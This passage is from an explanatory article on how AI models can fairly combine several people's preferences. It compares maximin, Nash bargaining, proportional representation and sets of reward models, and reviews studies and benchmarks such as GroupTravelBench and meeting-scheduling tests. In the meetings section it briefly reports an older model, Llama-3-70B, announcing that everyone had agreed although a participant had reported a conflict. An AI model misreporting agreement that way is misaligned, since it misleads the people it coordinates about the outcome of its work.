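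In a test of following instructions, Nash-MTL's average scores were 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.67 for obeying constraints and 0.96 for conciseness. Equal weights gave 0.72, 0.69 and 0.90, so Nash-MTL's lowest score (0.63) was below the lowest score with equal weights (0.69). Nash-MTL's helpfulness score varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The test measured "helpfulness" only by word count, capped at 150 words, so a low score doesn't mean any user was dissatisfied.

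In theory, every Nash update improves all the objectives at once if the gradients are exact and the steps are very small. Real training estimates the gradients from a limited number of responses, so using a fair rule at each step doesn't guarantee a fair final result.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods of this kind are too cautious. If no goal may ever get worse, training can stop at a poor compromise when reaching a better one requires a temporary loss. Their alternative, Pareto-lenient consensus, discounts a loss on one goal when the others gain. It multiplies the loss by 2/(1 + e^(S/τ)), where S is the estimated gain to the other goals and τ controls how quickly the discount grows. With τ = 1 and S = 2, the loss counts for 24% of its size.

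The researchers trained Llama models to be helpful and harmless and had DeepSeek-V3.2 score the answers out of ten. With equal weights, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, which looks for updates that improve every goal. Two other methods for combining the goals averaged 6.49 and 6.18. But a model trained on just one of the two goals averaged 7.13, higher than all three rival methods, so outscoring them is not a demanding test. The comparison included neither maximin nor Nash bargaining.

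This leniency is a reasonable risk when the objectives are goals. If they were people, it would reverse the priority that maximin gives to the worst-off, because Ben's losses would count least when everyone else was gaining most. Tan and colleagues prove that the discount fades as training settles, under assumptions that include shrinking noise in the estimated gains. However, the best values of τ in their experiments were 0.01 and 0.05. At τ = 0.05, a gain of just 0.2 for the others reduces the weight of a loss to about 4%, so Ben would need some guarantee that his losses would be addressed later.

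The models trained in this research had at most about eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how the methods compare on the much larger models most people use.

### Who draws the groups?

MaxMin-RLHF learns who belongs to each group, but the designer chooses how many groups there are. In the experiments, the researchers had created two groups and set the algorithm to find two. With real users, nobody knows the right number, and the choice matters because a group's average doesn't show the differences within it. Suppose half of one group has a utility of 10 and the other half has 2, while everyone in a second group has 5. The first group's average is 6, so maximin prioritizes the second group, although the worst-off people are in the first.

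Splitting groups more finely can expose such people, but it also changes how much each side gets. Suppose an assistant divides 40 hours between engineers and sales staff, who value time equally. Maximin gives each department 20 hours. If the designer lists sales as two groups that need different work, each of the three groups gets 13 hours and 20 minutes, so sales gets two-thirds of the total. If the two sales groups need the same work, maximin still gives each department 20 hours, but a Nash product with one factor per group gives sales two-thirds. Raising each factor to the power of the group's headcount would keep sales' share under the Nash product from depending on how sales is divided into groups.

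Maximin doesn't weight groups by size, so a department of five can get as much time as one of 50. This protects small groups, but it also gives people a reason to present themselves as a separate group. Treating each person as a group of one, the extreme case, is closest to the moral idea behind maximin, but the assistant would have few comparisons from each person. Training would then tend to concentrate on whoever had the lowest estimated reward, and that estimate may be low only because that person's reward model is the least accurate.

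Someone also has to decide which preferences deserve this protection. One of the simulated groups wanted unfriendly answers, and maximin treated that preference as equal to the preference for friendly ones. Unfriendly answers do little harm, but the same rule would give equal priority to a group that wanted abusive answers or help with fraud.

People may not form stable groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences change with context and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Ana may agree with Ben about the length of an email but disagree with him about its tone. A method that assigns each person to one permanent group has to get at least one of these preferences wrong, unless it creates a separate group for every combination of tastes.

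Without records of who made each comparison, the groups can be impossible to recover even in principle. Suppose half the users rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Users then split 50–50 on every pair of responses. They also split 50–50 on every pair if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. The pooled comparisons are identical, even though A is the favourite of half the users in the first population and of none in the second.

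### Representing people in proportion

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no labels for people or groups. It defines a group as everyone with the same favourite response, and aims for the model to produce each response roughly as often as people rank it first. If 80% of users prefer long answers and 20% prefer short ones, the model should give short answers 20% of the time. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, ordinary RLHF and Nash learning would both give long answers every time.

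Pooled comparisons don't show how many people rank a response first, so the method uses an upper limit, uᵢ, which is the share of people who prefer response i to its strongest rival. This share includes everyone who ranks i first, because they prefer it to every other response. The model then produces response i with probability uᵢ divided by the sum of the limits for all responses.

With two responses, this gives exact proportionality. In the example where every pair splits 50–50, each limit is 1/2, so each response gets a third. A response that half the population ranks first therefore gets two-thirds of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is also two-thirds when there are three responses.

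The method also limits manipulation. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. For a group of 20%, the limit is 60%, which is still three times its share, though it is usually tighter in practice.

Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With it, every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while RLHF and Nash learning both left some group's favourite with nothing. But the proportional method's recommendation was less popular, winning 60% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film, compared with 78% for RLHF's.

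The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-3B trained on preferences simulated by GPT-4.1. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-represented group got 14% of its proportional share, compared with 13% under direct preference optimisation, a common substitute for RLHF. When groups wanted different styles, it got 50%, compared with 38%. GPT-4.1 also classified the answers, which added noise to these estimates.

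Proportionality suits a shared choice that repeats, such as the music in an office. It suits a chatbot less well. If one user in five wants short answers, that user would still get long ones four times out of five, when the chatbot could ask which they prefer. Proportionality also depends only on how often each person's favourite appears, so it gives no direct credit to a second choice that everyone would accept.

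### A set of reward models

Halpern and colleagues learn a set of reward models, with weights that add up to 1, to preserve disagreement between annotators instead of resolving it during training. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that favour the first have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, models with 70% of the weight should score the detailed answer higher. The models don't correspond to fixed groups, so one person can agree with one model about length and another about tone.

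Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even with only one prompt and exact data, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If we could pick k annotators at random and use their true reward functions, the expected squared error in the predicted share would be at most 1/(4k) for any pair of responses, so 25 reward functions would keep the typical error to 10 percentage points or less. Annotators' true reward functions aren't available in practice, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time, fitting each new one to the remaining errors. In their experiments, the resulting sets matched annotators' disagreements better than the best possible single reward could.

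The designer then trains a language model for each reward and decides how to use the models. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest drawing a model at random for each answer, or showing several answers when people have good reasons to disagree. An assistant could also let each user pick a model. These options work well for advice or drafts but don't determine how to divide Ana and Ben's week, where a random draw in proportion to the weights would bring back proportional representation.

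Halpern and colleagues also prove that a designer can remove reward models that disagree with almost everyone while keeping the set approximately calibrated. This can exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude people with unusual needs. Suppose 5% of users need very simple language because of a disability, and the other 95% mildly prefer ordinary prose. Proportional representation gives the 5% a suitable answer one time in 20, and removing the reward models that represent them might take away even that. Maximin could give them a suitable answer every time, if the assistant recognises them as a group and can tell how much more the answers matter to them.

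## Which compromises do people endorse, and what do current assistants deliver?

Arguments for the sum, the Nash product and maximin often appeal to what seems fair in a single example. Several research groups have run experiments that put such choices to many people. Most participants rejected outcomes that leave someone with almost nothing, but the results don't support a single formula, partly because the questions and options differed between experiments.

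### Three proposals for three groups

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. Depending on the version, the benefit was cheaper visits, shorter waits, shorter journeys or extra years of life. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

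In the main set of cases, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Maximizing the sum and maximizing the Nash product led to different proposals in only 162 of the 19,657 possible cases, or 0.8%. When the researchers drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, the two rules gave different results about 17% of the time. Participants saw one sample of cases where the results differed and another where they matched.

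Some participants also saw charts. In one, the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area. In the other, each proposal was a three-dimensional box, and the one with the highest product had the largest volume. The table gives the results for the main set.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the other proposal | Chose the shared recommendation when the rules agreed |
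|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area (sum) | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume (product) | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

Participants clearly favored the product in every condition, most strongly when they saw only the chart that illustrates the sum. The random cases showed the same preference. Many people seem to have struggled with the numbers when they had no charts, since when both rules recommended the same proposal, they chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Only 20% of applicants passed the qualifying test, so the participants were unusually good at reading charts.

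This is good evidence against the plain sum, but weaker evidence for the product. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product can rank two proposals in strictly opposite orders only if one proposal gives every group 51 and the other gives one group 1 and the other two 101. The second has the higher total, 203 against 153, but a much lower product. Anyone who wants equal benefits, or the highest minimum, will also choose the first.

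Moore and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever the two differed, but at two settings of the penalty, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules gave the same choice in every case. The researchers also report a strong preference for the product over the minimum. In the main set, however, whenever the product ranks one option above another, the minimum either agrees or ties, so only the random cases can show whether people would accept a lower minimum for a higher product.

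The wording also helped the Nash product match people's choices, because it described the numbers as improvements on the present and so made the present the zero point. Suppose the version about years of life had instead given total lifespans for people who would otherwise live to 70. The choice would then be between (121, 121, 121) and (71, 171, 171), and the second has the higher product. People would probably still prefer the first, so the Nash product would no longer predict their choice.

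The two rules may rarely give different answers in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both to existing data and found that the answers differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) from a tool that lists values for and against an action, and in 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%) built from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom driverless cars should save. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers turned the data into utilities. They probably understate how often the rules would differ over something like Ana and Ben's week, where every hour for one person is an hour less for the other.

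The researchers gave the same cases to language models that are now several generations old. When the product and sum rules favored different proposals, GPT-4 chose the product rule's proposal 83% to 93% of the time, depending on which rule the prompt described, and never chose the sum rule's. Claude 3 Opus chose the product rule's proposal 86% to 94% of the time. Yet when both rules favored the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it only 40% to 65% of the time. A model that simply picked the most equal-looking proposal would produce this pattern. It would usually choose the product rule's proposal when the rules disagreed, because that proposal is the more equal one, but would do badly when the best proposal was unequal.

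### The question and the options

The word "compromise" suggests that everyone gives something up, so a proposal that gives one group almost nothing hardly counts as one. Other wordings and options have produced different winners.

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked how a manager should choose one drink to serve to two guests. They avoided the word "fair" because it tends to make people think of equality and helping the needy, while asking which society people would like to live in also draws attention to the total. Participants' choices fitted maximin best, though they were also consistent with maximising the total and, to a lesser extent, with reducing inequality.

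In one example from Gates and colleagues, four drinks give two guests utilities of 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, and 2 and 12. Maximin picks the second drink and the sum picks the third. The Nash product, which they didn't include among their candidate rules, also picks the third, with 44 against 40 for the second. The product can therefore favor either the worst-off person or the higher total, depending on the options. In the health experiment, it mostly agreed with maximin when maximin and the sum conflicted.

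Participants also moved towards maximising the total when the researchers told them that they were players in the task themselves. When the task had several steps, they applied maximin to the whole task rather than to each step separately. This suggests that people would accept an assistant that favours Ana today if it makes it up to Ben later.

Moore and colleagues cite older experiments by Bruner, and a similar result from Frohlich and colleagues, in which participants choosing between distributions of resources preferred the highest total to the best outcome for the least advantaged. These findings don't conflict with a preference for the Nash product, because someone can prefer it to both of these objectives.

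*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes the result from Frohlich and colleagues a little differently, as support for mixed principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with some maximisation. Neither the health experiment nor the drinks experiment tested such a rule, although it is easier to explain to users than the Nash product.

### Choosing a rule before knowing who benefits

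Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own position would put the worst-off first, and Harsanyi argued that they would maximise the average. Weidinger and colleagues tested these claims with an AI assistant in five online studies that recruited 2,508 people.

Each participant joined a group of four that earned rewards by harvesting trees. The other three members were computer programs, although participants in most of the studies believed they were people. Some positions had far more trees than others. The participant chose which of two rules an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The first rule was to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. The second was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had plenty. Some participants chose before they learned their position and others afterwards.

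In the first study, the odds of choosing the rule that favoured the worst-off were 9.3 times as high among people who didn't know their position. In the next three studies they were 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. Not knowing their position therefore made people more likely to choose this rule, but the ratios don't show whether most people chose it. A ratio of 2.6, as in the second study, could mean that the share choosing it rose from 20% to 39% or from 50% to 72%.

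After the game, participants moved to a new random position, and the researchers asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, among people whose earlier choice would now count against them, 66% of those who had favoured the worst-off without knowing their position stood by that rule, compared with 30% of those who had known it. For the rule of collecting as many trees as possible, the figures were 29% and 33%. This result is useful for a shared assistant because users may have to live with a rule after they discover whom it favours. It also supports Rawls's claim that people could willingly keep to principles chosen without knowing their own position.

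The reasons for people's choices are less clear. In the first study, among participants who chose without knowing their own position, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. In the fourth study, the researchers told participants that the other players were bots, and not knowing their own position still made participants more likely to help the worst-off. They had nobody to be fair to, so caution or habit probably played some part.

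Wording may have mattered too. The rules normally came with descriptions, one of which mentioned "the players who are most disadvantaged". In the fifth study, the researchers labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead, and the effect on choices was no longer statistically significant. That study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but the first study found a large effect with about the same number.

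Participants also had only two options, so someone who wanted to help disadvantaged players without reducing the total too much could express this only by choosing the first rule. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, one of the researchers calls prioritising the worst-off "a good starting point" for such systems and adds that experiments like theirs can't replace democratically legitimate decisions. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, which supports giving some priority to people who are badly off but doesn't show how much.

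### When the rule makes no difference

Even if people agree on a rule, using it may not change what they get. Bakker and colleagues found this when they used a 70-billion-parameter language model to help small groups in the United Kingdom agree on questions such as whether to lower speed limits.

Each person in a group of four or five wrote a short opinion, and the model drafted candidate statements from these opinions. The researchers then selected among the candidates using three rules: highest average predicted agreement, highest Nash product and highest minimum predicted agreement. Participants rated their agreement with the selected statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers scored these ratings on all three measures. No rule came out ahead on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only difference clearly larger than chance was that statements chosen for their average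 agreement did better on the lowest rating than statements chosen to raise the lowest rating.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting for the average already helped the strongest dissenters, which left the other rules little to add. Their main experiments support this, since the lowest rating in the group was higher for statements selected by the average than for statements from the same model chosen without a welfare function. The groups also weren't very divided, and on about half the questions everyone who took a side took the same one. In 41% of the cases where a group was split, the system still found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

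The reward model that predicted people's agreement may be another cause. It was trained on comparisons, which don't determine the zero point of each person's scale, so maximizing the lowest predicted agreement may have protected people who only appeared unhappy.

The result may not extend to dividing a scarce resource. A good sentence can please everyone, but an hour spent on Ana's tasks can't be spent on Ben's.

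### Recommenders and the "least misery" rule

Computer systems used maximin for groups long before language models. A group recommender chooses one film, restaurant or playlist for several people, usually by predicting each person's rating and combining the predictions. Under the "least misery" rule, an option's score is the lowest rating anyone in the group would give it. PolyLens, a 2001 film recommender for small groups, used this rule.

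Suppose four friends would rate one film 5, 5, 5 and 2 out of five, and another film 3 each. Under the least misery rule, they would watch the second, because its lowest rating is higher. They would watch the first if they maximized the average rating or the product of the ratings, which is 250 for the first film and 81 for the second. Least misery makes some sense for an evening together, because one miserable person can spoil it for the others. The rule is harder to use in larger groups, where someone will dislike almost any film.

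Like any form of maximin, it also gives power to people who are hard to please. A variant called "average without misery" removes every option that anyone would rate below a set threshold, then picks the option with the highest average rating from the rest. This resembles the guaranteed minimum in Frohlich and colleagues' work, as described by Weidinger and colleagues. The friends see the first film if the threshold is 2 and the second if it is 3.

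These rules are crude, but users can understand them and check whether the system followed them. Group travel planning systems have also used explicit formulas, but they usually receive everyone's preferences as numbers at the start. A conversational assistant has to find out what people want first.

### Planning a trip together

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 650 simulated group trips in China. The groups averaged 4.2 people with preferences of their own, and 77% of the trips included at least one conflict between members. An assistant talked to the group in a shared chat, looked up hotels, transport and prices, and wrote a single itinerary. The simulated travellers spoke only when the assistant addressed them or when a plan violated something they felt strongly about.

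A traveller gained 2 points for each strong preference the itinerary met and 1 for each weak one, and lost the same amount for each one it violated. The benchmark reports the group's average score and, as its measure of fairness, the lowest score as a percentage of the highest. These are the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Preferences identified | Average utility | Lowest score as a share of the highest | Valid itineraries |
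|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 10.47 | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.66 | 52% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.63 | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 7.21 | 48% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning version) | 22% | 5.72 | 48% | 0% |

The first column shows that eight of the nine models identified less than a third of what the travellers wanted. An assistant can't balance preferences it never learned about, whichever welfare function it uses. Pleasant conversation was also a poor guide to results for GPT-5.1, which got the second-highest score for how it handled the process from another language model acting as judge, but came only fifth on average utility.

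Most itineraries failed at least one of nine basic checks on transport, lodging, timing and costs. A single failure made the whole plan invalid, so some of the invalid plans may have needed only a small correction. Still, most of the utility in the table comes from plans a group couldn't have followed as written. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

The fairness score ignores how well off people are. For Ana and Ben, the maximin outcome of (2.86, 2.86) scores 100% and the even split of hours, (5, 2), scores 40%. But a wasteful assistant that gave each of them only 1 would also score 100%. In the table, the small Qwen3-4B has a higher fairness score than Qwen3.5-Plus, but if each had served two people with exactly the average results shown, the worse-off person would have had about 3.7 with Qwen3-4B and 5.4 with Qwen3.5-Plus.

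People with more preferences can earn more points, so some of the gap between the highest and lowest scores may reflect how much each person asked for. Nobody knows the best score these groups could have reached either, so the results show that outcomes were uneven but not how much of the unevenness a better assistant could have avoided.

Assistants could also divide a group so that people with different tastes spent part of the trip apart. The benchmark's penalty for this is small. Splitting a group of four in two subtracts an average of a quarter of a point per person, while meeting one more strong preference adds 2 points to one person's score. Separating people therefore often scores better than finding a compromise, though separation may suit colleagues at a conference better than a family on holiday.

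### Meetings, secrets and unstated rules

Yang and colleagues tested a similar problem in the workplace by having models schedule meetings for several people with equal standing. Their tests of conflicting instructions, by contrast, assume a fixed ranking of authority. To schedule a meeting, the assistant had to ask for missing information and find a time that every required person could attend. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80% of cases, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 73%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded in about 69%.

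Success fell for most models when people revealed only part of their availability at first; GLM-5.3, for example, dropped from 85% to 75%. Larger groups also lowered success rates and needed more rounds of messages. In one failure, Llama-3-70B, an older model, announced that everyone had agreed even though a participant had reported a conflict.

This test rules out any time when a required person is unavailable. It doesn't measure whether the same colleague always gets the inconvenient time, so an assistant could score 100% while being consistently unfair to one person. The sum, the Nash product and maximin matter only when several times are possible and people prefer different ones.

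A shared assistant also has to use private information without revealing it. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for withholding restricted information but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1 on the same measures, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. GLM-5.3 scored above 92 on both. If Ben fears that the assistant will tell Ana why he needs Thursday afternoon, he may not explain, and the assistant will then apply any fair rule to an inaccurate account of his needs.

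Few of these systems have a stated rule for combining what people want. Bakker and colleagues' system does, and so do recommenders that use least misery. Yang and colleagues write the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of users' utilities, within limits set by authority and privacy, but someone else has to supply the weights. They leave general ways of combining preferences to future work. GroupTravelBench reports average utility and fairness separately and gives no formula for trading one off against the other.

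*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* suggests that the gap extends beyond these examples. The review covers 58 studies published up to September 2026 and identifies 118 cases where involving more people created a risk. Researchers had built or tested a response in 32 of these cases (27%) and had only proposed one in another 70. The only tested response for coordinating people's wishes was a way for one person's assistant to notice missing information and request it from another person's assistant. None of the studies demonstrated a reliable way to turn several people's preferences into a workable and fair final plan.

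The review probably understates existing work, because it excluded papers that introduced a method for serving several users without tying it to a specific risk. That would rule out many of the algorithms for Nash welfare and maximin, few of which have been part of a complete assistant. According to the review, people who use shared assistants want to see which preferences the assistant considered, which it left out and how it resolved conflicts. An assistant could show this for Ana and Ben's week by listing the tasks it took on, the tasks it postponed and the rule that divided the hours.
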